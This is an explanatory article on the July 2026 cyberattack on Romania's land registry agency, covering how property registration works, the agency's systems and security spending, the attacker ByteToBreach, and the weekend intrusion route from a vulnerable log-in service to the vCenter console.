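# The July 2026 cyberattack on Romania's land registry

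## The land registry and the computers that ran it

On 14 July 2026 an intruder knocked out the computer systems of Romania's National Agency for Cadastre and Land Registration (ANCPI), and property sales stopped across the country for about four weeks. According to the government and the National Cyber Security Directorate (DNSC), which investigated, the intruder got in through a known software flaw and deleted about 100 of 1,083 virtual machines, but left the central property database intact. Many news reports instead said that a hacker had used stolen log-in details to erase the entire land registry.

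ANCPI keeps the official record of Romania's land and buildings, and is the country's only authority for land registration, surveying and official mapping. Much of what outsiders can learn about its systems comes from ANCPI's *Servicii mentenanță software* (2026), a specification for companies bidding to maintain its main application. The headquarters oversees 42 territorial offices, one for each county and one for Bucharest, which in turn oversee local bureaus. Registrars there, who normally need a law degree, decide what goes into the record. The development ministry, MDLPA (2021), told a senator that the system held 10,953,716 properties on 27 May 2021. The figure has presumably grown since, because ANCPI has been running a national programme to register the remaining properties.

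Each property appears in two linked records: the cadastre, a technical record of its location, area and boundaries, and the land book (*cartea funciară*), the legal record. The legal basis for both is Parlamentul României's *Legea cadastrului și a publicității imobiliare nr. 7/1996* (1996), which parliament has amended many times. Under the October 2019 version of the law, a land book has three parts. The first gives the property's cadastral number, measured area, address and buildings. The second names the owner and the deed that establishes the title, and records any ban on selling and any lawsuit over ownership. The third lists other people's claims against the property, such as a mortgage, a right of way or a creditor's seizure. A flat has its own land book, in addition to a collective one for the whole building.

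Staff read and update all this through a single national application called e-Terra, now in its third generation. All 42 offices depend on it, and notaries, surveyors, bailiffs and court experts file their applications through it. ANCPI describes e-Terra as critical to property dealings and says it runs around the clock, takes payment online, spares people the queue at the counter and keeps a property's history in one place without paper. *USAGE OF E-TERRA IN REAL ESTATE AND URBANISTIC REGISTER PUBLISHED*, by Dragomir, Zelenca and colleagues, also lists fewer paper files and quicker access to the archive among the system's aims.

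### One flat sale

In Romania, a notary has to authenticate the sale of a flat, and with few exceptions may do so only if the flat is already in the land book.

The notary begins by asking the registry for a land book extract, the official statement of what the flat's land book contains. Anyone can get an extract *for information*, and a notary may rely on it for some tasks, such as ending a right. For a sale or a new mortgage, the notary needs an extract *for authentication*, which is valid for ten working days from the day the registry logs the request. During those days, the registrar may not make any entry in that land book except the one the notary is preparing.

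The freeze matters as much as the information. Without it, Ana could sell the flat a second time, or one of her creditors could register a seizure, after the notary's check but before Mihai's registration. A printout from the month before would be a poor substitute, even if nothing had changed since, because it would not come with a freeze.

The notary uses the extract to check that Ana owns the flat and that there are no claims on it that Mihai has not agreed to. The parties then sign the sale and the mortgage, which is the only step that could go ahead with e-Terra switched off.

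Under Romanian law, the notary has until the next working day to send the application for registration to the local bureau. The bureau logs applications in order of arrival, giving each a date and a number. The registrar then checks the form of the deed, the parties' names and identity numbers, the flat's cadastral and land book numbers, and the fee. If everything is in order, the registrar issues a written decision and enters Mihai as the new owner in the second part of the land book and the bank's mortgage in the third. An application that arrives within the ten days takes priority, and the registrar must reject competing ones from the same period. If the deed shows that Mihai still owes part of the price, the registrar also enters a security right in Ana's favour without her asking.

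So the sale needs e-Terra before the signing, for the extract and the freeze, and again afterwards, to register the owner and the mortgage. Once the system was down, ANCPI could do none of this and could not process pending applications either, according to The Record's *Romania races to restore land registry after cyberattack disrupts property market*. The program started running again for staff on 11 August, but the registry still could not issue extracts, Ilie (2026) reported in *Aplicația e-Terra a fost repornită parțial*.

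### What registration does in law

Whether Mihai owns the flat when he signs, or only once the registrar has entered his name, depends on where the flat is.

Under Article 885 of the Romanian Civil Code, ownership passes only by registration, even between buyer and seller. Lawyers call this effect constitutive because the entry creates the right. But Article 56 of Law 71/2011, the law that put the code into operation, postpones this rule in each locality until the cadastre there is complete. Until then, registration has the weaker effect of making the right enforceable against third parties, which lawyers call opposability. *Legal effects of Registration*, a guide from the European Land Registry Association, says that ownership in these localities passes between buyer and seller when they sign before the notary. Crăciun's *Real estate publicity* describes opposability as the general rule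 under Law 7/1996 before the new code.

Even after ANCPI completes a locality's cadastre through systematic registration, the constitutive effect starts only with the first later entry based on a new deed.

In a locality with an unfinished cadastre, Mihai owns the flat in relation to Ana even if he hasn't registered, but he is poorly protected against everyone else. If Ana sold the flat again to somebody who registered first and knew nothing of the earlier sale, the Civil Code's protection for good-faith buyers could well favour the second buyer. Where the cadastre is complete and the stricter rule applies, Mihai has a contract but doesn't own the flat until the registrar records his purchase.

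An entry also does not finally settle who owns a property. A court can order the registry to correct an entry that does not match the true legal position, and ELRA notes that a person harmed by mistakes in keeping the land book can sue for damages.

None of these rules cancels a right because the registry has lost the entry. Article 34 of Law 7/1996 also provides for the loss of individual land books. If one is destroyed or becomes unusable, the registrar rebuilds it from all the surviving deeds and technical files, with the agreement of the people concerned, who can challenge the result. Ana would still have owned her flat if the database had been erased, but she would have lost her easiest proof of ownership, and the bank would have lost its easiest proof of its mortgage. This loss would have hurt most in localities where systematic registration is complete, because owners there prove their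 title with the land book extract.

### What exists on paper

If the registry's data and backups had both been erased, registrars would still have had a good deal to rebuild from. The law requires bureaus to keep an original or certified copy of the deed behind each entry. They also hold the land books and registers from before the present system. In August 2025, Portalul european e-Justiție's *Registrele funciare în țările UE*, an official European Union guide with text supplied by Romania, still described paper land books as in use and being converted to electronic form. When ANCPI finishes the cadastre in an area, the local authority receives a free copy of the plans and the cadastral register, so some of the technical record is also held outside the agency.

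The paper records have gaps, though. Once ANCPI opens new land books for an area, the old records lose their validity and go to the archive. People can consult them there for a property's history, but they don't show later sales. For some of the newest transactions, the bureau's own file may be electronic as well, because notaries can send deeds electronically and ANCPI has prided itself on a process without printing. A registrar would then have to go back to the notary or the owner for the deed.

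Article 34 suits small losses, such as a burnt volume or a flooded cellar. If each of the nearly eleven million properties counted in 2021 took one hour, which is a guess, applying it to all of them would take more than 6,000 working years, not counting disputes. If the records had really been erased and there were no usable backups, most people would probably still have legally owned their property but found it very hard to sell or mortgage for a long time.

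### Programs in one place, records in another

When a notary looks up a flat in e-Terra, a web server receives the request and passes it to an application server, the program that contains e-Terra's working rules. The application server retrieves the entry from the database, and the notary sees it laid out as a land book. Another component, built on software from the company ForgeRock, manages users' identities and access.

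ANCPI ran its applications on virtual machines. A virtual machine is a computer that runs as software. It has its own operating system and behaves on the network like any other computer, but it is stored on disk as a set of large files. One physical server can host many virtual machines. A program called a hypervisor runs them and divides the server's memory and processors among them. ANCPI's hypervisor was VMware ESXi. Administrators can manage the hypervisors through a console called vCenter, which lets them start, stop, copy or delete any virtual machine in the installation.

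That convenience also makes vCenter valuable to an intruder, who no longer has to break into each computer separately. Braincap, a consultancy that summarised DNSC's technical analysis, reports that the attacker used vCenter to list all 1,083 virtual machines before deleting about 100 of them.

The central database, which held the property and ownership records behind e-Terra, ran elsewhere, on Oracle Exadata, a line of machines built for Oracle's database software. In written answers published by Păvălașc (2026) in *Platformele cu bazele de date ale ANCPI sunt furnizate de Oracle*, ANCPI said that it administered and secured the database itself, with no outside contractor, while Oracle supplied updates and support. It added that the technical checks had found no sign that the attackers had compromised the Exadata system or reached its data.

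Deleting an application's virtual machine therefore does not delete the records that the application displays. Nobody can look anything up, but the entries are still in the database, and technicians can build a new copy of the program and connect it. On 20 July, six days into the outage, ANCPI's director, Laurențiu Blaga, said that nobody had breached the citizens' database in e-Terra, as Ionescu (2026) reported in *Șeful Cadastrului dă asigurări că „n-a fost spartă baza de date*. His statement is compatible with the outage, but proving it would require evidence from the database itself.

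Although the database runs on a separate machine, the application server has a working connection to it for fetching land books. An intruder who controls the server may try to use that connection. ANCPI also lists other systems, separate from the central database but linked to e-Terra, for scanned land books, the old registers and the property titles that the state issued under its land laws. A finding that the central database survived largely answers whether somebody erased the land registry, but it leaves open what happened to the scans.

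A known vulnerability is a software flaw that is already public, usually with a fix available. The one used in this attack dated from 2021, according to *Atacul de la ANCPI a exploatat o vulnerabilitate cunoscută din 2021* (Pană, 2026). Ransomware is a program that encrypts files so that the attacker can demand money for the key needed to read them. If it runs on a hypervisor, it can encrypt the files that make up many virtual machines at once. In double extortion, the attacker copies the data before encrypting it, then demands one payment to unlock the files and another to keep the copies private.

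Technicians usually restore encrypted or deleted data from a backup, which is a second copy. A backup does not help with copies the attacker has already taken. It must also be out of the attacker's reach, so administrators keep offline backups, disconnected from the network. DNSC's report on ANCPI mentions deleted backups, according to Bursa's *Government "cosmeticizes” the IT disaster at the Cadastre*.

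## The agency's security and the attacker's record before July 2026

It is hard to establish how well ANCPI protected these systems before July 2026. Commentators mostly cite a security team of two people and a security budget of about 0.2% of IT spending. Both figures come from second-hand accounts, and the two people did not work for ANCPI.

### The two-person team

Public Record, a Romanian investigative outlet, published the figure of two people on 17 July, three days after the outage began. A notary repeated it in a text that circulated among her colleagues, and Antipov (2026) relayed it to Russian-speaking readers in *Кадастр по-румынски*, under a headline about two people in place of a security system. According to the notary, Public Record's figure counted the staff of an outside company that ANCPI had hired for protection. Antipov does not say how many security specialists ANCPI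 itself employed.

The company was IT About IT, a Bucharest firm. *Servicii de protecție împotriva atacurilor cibernetice și a virușilor informatici* (2026), an award notice in the European Union's tender database, lists the terms of its work. In December 2023 ANCPI signed a four-year agreement with the firm. IT About IT would update the agency's existing security software, install it on new equipment, give technical support and check periodically that the software was working. The agreement covered the headquarters, the territorial offices and the national mapping centre. ANCPI received two bids and chose on price alone.

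The agreement was worth up to 1,481,760 lei before tax, or about $330,000. (Antipov's figure of $85,000 is roughly one year's share.) For 4,500 users over 48 months, the maximum works out to just under seven lei (about $1.50) per user per month, which is around what an organisation pays for antivirus software. The tasks were in line with that price. The notice does not mention watching the network for intruders, patching servers or keeping backups, and Public Record reportedly found no mention of backups in the full specification.

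Two people could probably have done this job, if that was the firm's size. ANCPI's notice lists it as a small enterprise, a class that normally starts at ten employees but can also include a smaller firm with high revenue. The contract did not require the firm to defend more than a thousand virtual machines around the clock, which two people could not have done.

ANCPI ordered the service in instalments, sometimes for a single month. By the end of December 2025 it had placed six orders worth 651,700 lei, equal to 25 monthly payments of 26,068 lei. Bursa reports that the latest order was dated 30 April 2026 but doesn't give its length, so it is unclear whether the firm's service extended to July.

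The rest of the work presumably fell to ANCPI's own IT staff, who also secured the central database. Oracle would not tell Păvălașc whether a flaw in its products had played a part in the attack. It answered that the security of a system run by a customer depends on how the customer configures, monitors and updates it. Irineu Darău, the acting minister for digital transformation, said on 20 July that isolating and fixing such vulnerabilities was entirely ANCPI's job, according to Agerpres' *Digital Transformation minister* (2026).

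### Spending and audits

In a summary for Austrian companies preparing for new security rules, the law firm CMS says ANCPI's security budget was only about 0.2% of its IT budget over the past 20 years. CMS attributes the figure to unnamed security researchers but does not give the amounts behind it or explain what the researchers counted as security.

The known contracts allow a rough check of the 0.2% share. An earlier agreement with IT About IT, from 2019, was worth about 950,000 lei, according to the business daily Ziarul Financiar. *ANCPI cyberattack (2026)* (Hulea, 2026) repeats the newspaper's figures. If the 2019 and 2023 agreements were ANCPI's only security spending in 20 years, a 0.2% share would imply total IT spending of around 1.2 billion lei.

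But ANCPI spent more than that on security. Rescana (2026), a security company that reviewed DNSC's findings, reports that the agency also had firewalls and a FortiSIEM, which collects and analyses security logs. It also needed people to run these systems. Counting only contracts with "security" in the title would therefore give too low a figure. The 0.2% may be about right, but it is weak evidence without its source.

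Bursa reported that the maintenance contract for e-Terra was worth 15.77 million lei, more than ten times the value of the 2023 security agreement, though the two may cover different periods.

The 2023 agreement included periodic technical audits, but only to check whether the protective software was working, not whether an outsider could break in. Bursa complained on 28 July that the government had not explained which security audits ANCPI had undergone. A competent security audit would probably have caught several of the weaknesses that DNSC described after the attack, such as a network with almost no internal barriers and servers without antivirus software.

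Some evidence of the agency's security comes from files that the attacker, ByteToBreach, published in July. They include what appears to be a detailed map of ANCPI's Active Directory, the Microsoft system that keeps an organisation's user accounts, computers and permissions. The Israeli security firm KELA found entries for computers running Windows XP, Windows 7 and Windows Server 2003, all of which Microsoft had stopped supporting years earlier. KELA's *ByteToBreach* also reports that one of at least 69 sets of centrally managed settings was named "DISABLE WINDOWS FIREWALL". Such directories often keep entries for machines scrapped long ago, and a name alone does not prove that the setting was in force. Still, CMS's mention of outdated operating systems and disabled firewalls closely matches KELA's findings. KELA's article has no budget figure, so the 0.2% must come from somewhere else.

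### Warnings to patch

DNSC's director, Dan Cîmpean, told the Romanian outlet G4Media that the attack was not very complex. According to The Record's account of the interview, the intruder used leaked credentials and known vulnerabilities that the authorities had recently warned organisations to patch. Hulea, a consultant at Braincap, instead describes the vulnerabilities as ones "that the authorities had been notified about recently", and adds that Cîmpean believed ANCPI could have prevented the attack.

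The two versions do not establish who issued the warning or who received it. ANCPI could easily have overlooked a general bulletin to all organisations, but its failure would be much harder to excuse if it had been warned by letter that one of its own servers was vulnerable. Neither account gives a date for the warning or cites a document addressed to ANCPI.

Rescana identifies the flaw through which the intruder entered as CVE-2021-35464, in ForgeRock's log-in software, and cites an alert about attacks that exploited it, which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published on 12 July 2021. The intruder used the flaw at ANCPI on 10 July 2026, so even without a letter, the agency had had almost five years to find out about it.

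*Atacul cibernetic care a blocat o lună piața imobiliară din România* (Filip, 2026) reports that thousands of passwords belonging to notaries, lawyers, engineers and public officials, including ANCPI employees, were on the internet before the attack. KELA also found credentials that may belong to ANCPI administrators. Infostealers, programs that copy saved passwords from an infected computer, had collected these credentials. KELA could not confirm that they still worked in July or that the intruder used them to get in.

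DNSC had limited means to follow up with every public body that ignored a warning. Pană (2026) reports in *DNSC funcţionează cu 20% din personalul prevăzut de lege* that DNSC was working with 20% of the staff the law provides for while the number of cyberattacks doubled in 2026.

### The attack on Romanian Waters

Seven months before the land registry attack, a large ransomware attack hit another Romanian state body, Romanian Waters (*Administrația Națională Apele Române*), which manages the country's rivers, dams and flood defences. DNSC learned of it on 20 December 2025. In a press release the following evening, DNSC (2025) said the attack had affected about 1,000 systems at the authority and 10 of its 11 river-basin administrations. The systems included mapping and database servers, office computers, and email and web servers.

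The attackers had encrypted the files with BitLocker, Windows' built-in encryption tool, and left a note demanding contact within seven days. DNSC repeated its policy that victims should not contact or negotiate with attackers, to avoid financing the crime. The authority's website was still offline when TechRadar published *Ransomware attack on Romanian water agency hits over a thousand systems*.

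The public noticed fairly little, because the attack did not reach the equipment that controls dams. Control room staff gave instructions by voice to staff on site, who carried them out. ANCPI had no such fallback for issuing extracts.

DNSC also disclosed that Romanian Waters was outside the national system for protecting critical networks. The Cyberint centre, part of the domestic intelligence service SRI, runs that system. DNSC said the authorities had begun to bring Romanian Waters into it.

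The wider project did move forward. TED's *Cursuri de instruire în domeniul securității cibernetice* (2026), a notice in the EU tender database, is for security training under a project whose title nearly matches DNSC's description of the planned protection. A much larger purchase came only after the land registry had gone down. By 29 July 2026 SRI was launching a tender worth 234.9 million lei to strengthen public infrastructure against cyberattacks, according to Pană's *SRI lansează o licitaţie de 234,9 milioane de lei* (2026). DNSC's release dealt only with Romanian Waters, and it is unclear whether anyone had considered the same protection for ANCPI before July.

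The notary whose text Antipov reports wrote that nobody had been held accountable for the first attack and that the authorities had learned nothing from it that could have prevented the next. She also pointed out that the contractor with two employees had earlier worked for Romanian Waters. That is a good reason to examine the contracts, as she demanded, but it does not show that the firm caused either failure.

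### ByteToBreach's earlier victims

KELA published a profile of ByteToBreach in November 2025 and dated activity under that name to at least June of that year. ByteToBreach advertised on the messaging service Telegram and on DarkForums and Dread, two forums for trading stolen data and hacking advice. In August 2025 ByteToBreach added a website called "Pentesting Ltd" (pentesting means testing a client's defences by attacking them). The site displayed victims' logos as if they were customers' logos, along with a boast about "angry clients".

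ByteToBreach mostly offered databases, including airline passenger lists, bank employees' records, health data and government files. ByteToBreach sold some and gave others away, sometimes through Google Drive links, to prove that a break-in was real. After an attack on Uzbekistan's national airline, ByteToBreach kept releasing passport data in bulk to back up the claim. KELA considered most of the leaks credible, and some victims, including a Polish bank, acknowledged them.

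According to ByteToBreach's posts, the break-ins relied on known software flaws, passwords stolen by infostealers or phishing, and sometimes guessing. Cîmpean later blamed the same kinds of weakness for the attack on ANCPI. ByteToBreach also offered others $100 for each password hash they cracked, which means recovering the original password from the scrambled form that a system stores.

In November 2025 the security firm SOCRadar counted 35 known victims of ByteToBreach, 13 of them in finance. The blog *Hunting ByteToBreach* (2026) lists 60 organisations that ByteToBreach claimed as victims or that others linked to the name. They include 18 telecom and IT companies, 17 financial firms and eight government bodies. The blogger warns that being listed does not confirm a break-in.

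The earliest entry, Seychelles Commercial Bank, dates from February 2025, some months before KELA's starting point. The gap may not be significant, because the blog's dates can refer to the intrusion, the claim or the first report. The government entries before ANCPI include Mexico's tax authority, Panama's health ministry and Nigeria's company registry. Georgia's courts and Hungary's treasury follow later in July 2026. Nothing in the list suggests that the attacker had a particular interest in Romania.

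In interviews quoted by the blog, ByteToBreach gave money as the main motive and ruled out politics. Cîmpean also considered the ANCPI attack financially motivated, and the record of sales is better evidence of this motive than the interviews. ByteToBreach also claimed to have 16 years' hacking experience, to be a Christian and to have a rule against endangering patients. The list nevertheless includes several healthcare organisations. ByteToBreach explained the attacks on Brazilian health systems by claiming to have blocked off the parts that served patients.

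In July 2026 ByteToBreach went beyond this record in one respect, by claiming to have deployed ransomware at ANCPI. KELA's 2025 profile describes the theft and sale of data, and mentions ransomware only as something that others might deploy using stolen access.

### What DNSC's director meant by an access broker

Cîmpean called ByteToBreach an initial access broker. Such a broker breaks into an organisation and sells the access, such as a working administrator's password or a hidden connection to a server. The buyer, often a ransomware gang, then steals or encrypts the data and demands payment. Brokers can therefore look for whichever systems are easiest to enter, largely regardless of who owns them.

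In The Record's account, Cîmpean used the term for someone looking to make money from poorly protected systems, in contrast to a hacking group backed by a foreign state. The term also fits his view that the attack was fairly simple.

The label fits the July attack badly, though, because a broker in the strict sense would have sold the access and left. According to Hulea in *The ANCPI attack*, DNSC's technical analysis attributes the whole operation, from the first entry to the encryption and deletion, to what it calls the ByteToBreach group. ByteToBreach afterwards put ANCPI's data and source code up for sale, so "data thief and extortionist" would be a closer description.

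### Who may be behind the name

KELA has linked ByteToBreach to an individual in Oran, Algeria. It started with the identifier of ByteToBreach's account on Session, an encrypted messaging app, which led it to another DarkForums user. That user was active in June 2025 and went silent after someone accused them of a €500 scam.

KELA then searched its collection of infostealer data for that user's account names and found them among the saved log-ins of two computers in Algeria, one infected in September 2022 and the other in February 2024. The data also contained a name that ByteToBreach had once used on Telegram and a phone number tied to ByteToBreach's Telegram account.

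This evidence, especially the phone number, links the accounts fairly strongly. It is less clear who used them, because KELA found no sign of hacking-forum activity on either computer, and people share computers and trade accounts.

SOCRadar reported research that found Greek language and themes in accounts linked to ByteToBreach, and described the clues pointing to Algeria as small and inconclusive. It thought ByteToBreach was most likely a single skilled person or a small group. *Hunting ByteToBreach* points to India, largely because of an Instagram account with the same name that dates from October 2024. Instagram lists the account's location as India, and nine of the 17 accounts it follows are Indian.

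The problem with the Indian lead is that the account's owner wrote of just starting to learn hacking in November 2024, three months before the first attack on the blog's list. Either the 16 years of experience are invented, or the account belongs to someone else who chose the same name. The blogger names no suspect. ByteToBreach has denied being in Greece or Algeria and called the competing theories reassuring.

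Cîmpean said in July that investigators suspected the attacker was based in Algeria. KELA named the same country, but the match does not confirm its identification of the person. According to Hulea, a criminal investigation was under way by 22 July. Romanian authorities had not verified KELA's identification when The Record wrote about it that month, and Rescana's account, which runs to mid-September, still describes it as unverified.

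## How the attacker got in and moved through the network, 10 to 14 July

DNSC's interim technical analysis, numbered T66 and dated 22 July 2026, traces the intruder's route from the log-in page of ANCPI's payments site to vCenter, the console that controlled all the agency's virtual machines. The intruder took about three days to get there.

Hulea's summary of the analysis goes straight from the first entry on Friday 10 July to vCenter on Monday 13 July. Only Rescana dates the steps in between, which fell on the weekend. Two other accounts support parts of Rescana's version. Bursa describes the break-in to the application server, and Actualitatea Prahoveană's *Raport DNSC după atacul cibernetic la Cadastru* (2026) reports that the intruder took source code from the agency's internal repository.

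### Friday: the log-in page

The public pays for ANCPI's services through the ePay site. Customers sign in through a separate service built on ForgeRock's OpenAM software. According to DNSC, the intruder gained a first foothold in that sign-in service at 15:23:57 UTC (18:23 in Romania).

The attacker got in through the ForgeRock flaw that had been public since 2021. It lets anyone who can reach the log-in page run commands on the server behind it without an account.

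Hulea lists the service's direct exposure to the internet among the causes of the attack. Some exposure was unavoidable because customers have to reach a log-in page, but ANCPI could have patched the software and separated the server from the rest of its network. Organisations normally put public-facing servers in a buffer zone, known as a DMZ, which allows only a few controlled connections to the internal network. DNSC recommended this to ANCPI after the attack.

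Through the log-in service, which the intruder now controlled, the intruder could access the directory of ePay users. The intruder later planted a web shell, a hidden page on the server that accepts commands over the internet. A web shell can keep working after the owner patches the original flaw.

DNSC's analysis of the entry pairs the 2021 flaw with one from 2024 that, as Rescana points out, belongs to a different product, the mapping server GeoServer. ANCPI publishes maps online, so a GeoServer flaw could have mattered somewhere in its network. But Rescana treats the reference as an anomaly, and a mistake seems the most likely explanation in a document that DNSC finished eight days after the attack came to light. The main finding still stood in September, when officials presented a full chronology to parliament and the 2021 flaw was the headline of Pană's report.

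The intelligence service SRI says it raised the alarm under the governments of Florin Cîțu and Nicolae Ciucă, who were prime ministers between December 2020 and June 2023 (Novacovici, 2026, *SRI spune că a anunțat criza de la Cadastru*). SRI's Cyberint centre has sent Romanian public institutions 1,304 warnings about weaknesses in their systems since 2021. The ForgeRock flaw became public in that period, so one of the warnings may well have concerned it. But the total covers every institution and every kind of weakness, so we can't tell from it whether SRI told ANCPI about this particular server.

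### Saturday: the application server

On 11 July the intruder broke into ANCPI's IBM WebSphere application server through its Java management interface, which lets administrators control the software from another computer. The interface did not require a password, and the intruder used it to run code on the server.

Bursa reports that the intruder then decrypted administrators' credentials. A server that logs in to other systems by itself needs the actual passwords, so it has to store them in a recoverable form rather than as the hashes a website can use to check its customers' passwords. Anyone who takes over the server can usually recover the passwords too.

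ANCPI's administrators had reused passwords on several devices and services, so a password from a payments server could also give access to systems unrelated to payments. The usual way to limit such damage is to give each system its own password.

### Sunday: the code repository and the monitoring tools

On 12 July the intruder moved to GitLab, where ANCPI kept the source code of its applications, and again used a flaw from 2021. GitLab had released a fix in April 2021. Administrators often update internal servers last because they assume outsiders can't reach them. This is risky on any network, and especially on ANCPI's, which DNSC described as almost unsegmented. Once the intruder controlled one server, little prevented connections to the others.

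The repository held code for projects including e-Terra, the payments system and the maps. Code can show an intruder how the systems fit together, and developers sometimes leave passwords in it. Rescana recommends banning the reuse of GitLab passwords in vCenter and in Kerberos, which checks identities across a Windows network. This suggests that at least one password worked in all three.

The intruder also took over two monitoring tools that day, Zabbix and FortiSIEM. Zabbix checks whether servers are working and can run scripts for administrators. The intruder used the script feature to open a remote connection. FortiSIEM collects logs, and ANCPI had installed it to help detect intruders. The intruder took more credentials from it. Rescana recommends that such systems store no secrets in reversible form, so ANCPI's FortiSIEM presumably stored them that way.

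To keep control, the intruder installed a tunnelling tool, which passes traffic through a compromised computer to others on the same network, and a remote-control program disguised as a routine system service. Security software on the servers might have caught either one. ANCPI had Bitdefender only on employees' workstations, and every known step of the intrusion took place on servers. The agency's contractor, IT About IT, could therefore have kept Bitdefender up to date without affecting the attack.

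ANCPI had kept Zabbix, the tool that monitored its servers, more up to date than vCenter, the console that could delete them. Its version of Zabbix, 7.4, dates from 2025. Its version of vCenter, 6.0, first came out in 2015, and VMware stopped supporting it in March 2020, so it had gone without security fixes for six years.

### Monday: vCenter

On 13 July the intruder logged in to vCenter as an administrator. According to Hulea, the connection came from ePay's virtual machine, so the intruder was still working from the payments server after a weekend of exploring the network.

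Two missing controls made this possible, one of which was network separation. A payments server does not need to contact the console that manages every other machine, and a properly divided network would have blocked the connection. Normally only a few administrators' computers can reach a console like vCenter.

The other was a second login factor, such as a code from an administrator's phone. Hulea reports that ANCPI did not require one for privileged accounts, so a correct password was enough. A second factor would not have protected against the flaws in the login service and GitLab, or the management interface with no password. It is also hard to apply to accounts that programs use automatically. But it works well for a person logging in to a console, and the intruder was posing as such a person.

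It is less clear which password opened vCenter. Bursa's account suggests it was one the intruder had decrypted after breaking into the application server, while Rescana's advice suggests it was one also used for GitLab. Both could be right, because ANCPI reused its passwords widely.

Inside vCenter, the intruder could see all 1,083 virtual machines. The intruder then reached the hypervisors running them over SSH, the usual method for logging in to a server remotely. Hulea adds that the intruder exploited several of these servers to get a command line, so passwords may not have been enough even at this stage. The intruder then ran the encryption program, bytetocrypt, and deleted about 100 virtual machines.

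### 86 hours

ANCPI's IT staff detected the attack on Tuesday 14 July at about 05:45 UTC (08:45 in Romania), 86 hours and 21 minutes after the first foothold. Bursa reported the 86-hour figure on 28 July, and it was still appearing in headlines in September, including *Hackerii au avut acces la sistemele ANCPI timp de 86 de ore* (Pană, 2026). On the day that article came out, DNSC complained that a G4Media report on the attack, published the day before, contained nothing new (*DNSC face precizări privind informațiile apărute în spațiul public*, Curierul Național, 2026).

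DNSC calculated the 86 hours using a detection time on Tuesday, 14 July, but Bursa noticed that ANCPI's notification to DNSC, sent that day, described an incident "detected on July 13". If that date is right, the intruder went unnoticed for 54 to 78 hours, depending on the time of day. Someone may have seen systems failing on Monday night without recognising an attack until the morning, or the notification may have given the date of the damage.

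The starting time is also uncertain, since 15:23:57 is only the earliest trace that investigators found. The firewall that filtered web traffic to ePay kept its logs for about seven minutes, so DNSC must have taken that time from another record, perhaps one on the log-in server. If only the firewall recorded an earlier visit, that record had been overwritten by Tuesday morning. The 86 hours are therefore best read as a minimum.

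Bursa treats the delay as one of the main parts of the failure and stresses that no employee noticed anything for three and a half days. That is a little harsh on the employees, because the period ran from Friday evening to Tuesday morning and included only one full working day. The delay was also not especially long for this kind of attack, since intruders often spend a week or more in a network before anyone finds them.

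It is fairer to criticize the agency for its monitoring. ANCPI appears not to have watched its network around the clock, even though e-Terra was supposed to run continuously. There were many signs to notice, including a payments server logging in to vCenter, which should almost never happen and is easy to set an alarm for.

The weekend was the most important period of the intrusion. By Rescana's dates, at least 53 hours passed between the first foothold and the log-in to vCenter. If someone had spotted the intruder on Saturday or Sunday and cut off the payments server, ANCPI would still have had a data breach, but it would probably have kept its virtual machines.

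### Was it "a single stolen login"?

According to DNSC's analysis, the intruder got into ANCPI through a software flaw that did not require a login. The popular account, in which the intruder entered with a single stolen login and wrecked everything from there, is wrong about the entry but fits the events of Monday, 13 July, better.

| Date | System | How the intruder got in | Stolen password needed? |
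|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July | Log-in service for ePay | Flaw known since 2021 | No |
| 11 July | Application server | Management interface with no password | No |
| 12 July | GitLab | Flaw known since 2021 | No |
| 12 July | Zabbix and FortiSIEM | Script feature; the route into FortiSIEM is unclear | Unclear |
| 13 July | vCenter | Administrator's login | Yes |
| 13 July | Hypervisors | Remote login, plus an exploit | Probably |

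Only the vCenter step clearly depended on a stolen password. It was the decisive step because the intruder, who already controlled a number of servers, could now delete any virtual machine that ANCPI had.

The word "single" is also partly right. The intruder collected credentials from more than one place, so more than one login was stolen. But because ANCPI reused passwords and didn't ask for a second factor, one good password may have been enough for the last stage. Bursa makes this point about a single password, and Hulea makes it about a single account.

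Timing is probably part of the reason for the claim. Rescana's first write-up, dated 20 July, stressed reused credentials and the destruction of systems. DNSC's analysis is dated 22 July. Rescana then corrected its account to begin with the software flaw, but kept the credentials as central to the later stages.

DNSC director Cîmpean's interview with G4Media also dates from 20 July or earlier. In The Record's wording, the intruder combined known flaws with "previously leaked credentials", which only partly matches the written analysis. Both describe flaws and credentials being used together, but "previously leaked" suggests passwords already circulating before 10 July. In the step-by-step accounts of the analysis, the intruder takes passwords from ANCPI's own servers during the attack. Rescana's general description mentions "leaked/reused credentials", but its timeline includes no step where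 the intruder used a leaked credential.

Cîmpean may have been giving an early impression that the technical work later refined. The intruder may also have tried leaked passwords at some point, since KELA found administrators' credentials in circulation that may have belonged to ANCPI. Either way, Cîmpean's remark doesn't support the popular version, because he also named the software flaws.

A leaked administrator's password might have led to the same result without any software flaw. The intruder would still have needed a way to reach vCenter from outside, which the compromised payments server provided in July. Patching the log-in service would have closed the route the intruder took, but would not have fixed the reused passwords or the open network behind it.

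The leak from Lithuanian registers in May 2026 is much closer to what the phrase describes. Attackers got in using the logins of institutions that had permission to use the registers. Software updates do little to prevent this, because the system is responding normally to what looks like a legitimate user. Better defences are a second login factor, a cap on the number of records one account can retrieve, and an alert when an account suddenly requests far more than usual.

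The two kinds of login also allow different kinds of harm. A thief with an institution's account can normally look up and copy records but can't control the servers, while a thief with an administrator's account on vCenter can delete the servers without seeing any property records.

Most of the passwords exposed online before the attack on ANCPI seem to have belonged to outside users, which makes them more like the Lithuanian ones. A notary's password might let a thief look up land books, but it should not give access to vCenter. The exposed passwords therefore probably don't explain the July attack, though they could be enough for a quiet leak of property records. Filip (2026) reports in *ANCPI invocă „riscuri suplimentare de securitate”. La ce se referă* that ANCPI said it could neither confirm nor deny the exposure, citing additional security risks.

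## What the public was told in the first weeks

ANCPI first described the outage of 14 July as a "major technical incident". Over the following days it admitted a cyberattack, insisted that the property records were safe and stopped predicting when e-Terra would return. By 27 July, when the government confirmed a ransomware attack, a story had been circulating abroad for a week that a hacker had wiped the country's entire land registry.

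### The agency's first week

Sources disagree about the day ANCPI admitted the attack. The Record gives Tuesday 14 July, while Agerpres (2026), the national news agency, and bne IntelliNews' *Cyberattack cripples Romania's land registry, freezing property market before VAT deadline* (2026) give Wednesday 15 July. Wednesday is very probably right. Help Net Security's *Romania’s land registry hit by cyber attack, data allegedly for sale* describes two steps, first a technical incident and then a confirmed attack, and quotes a Facebook post that ANCPI published on the Wednesday. The Record seems to have merged the two steps. It says that on Tuesday ANCPI announced the most serious technical incident in its history, but Agerpres and bne IntelliNews both place that phrase in the Wednesday statement.

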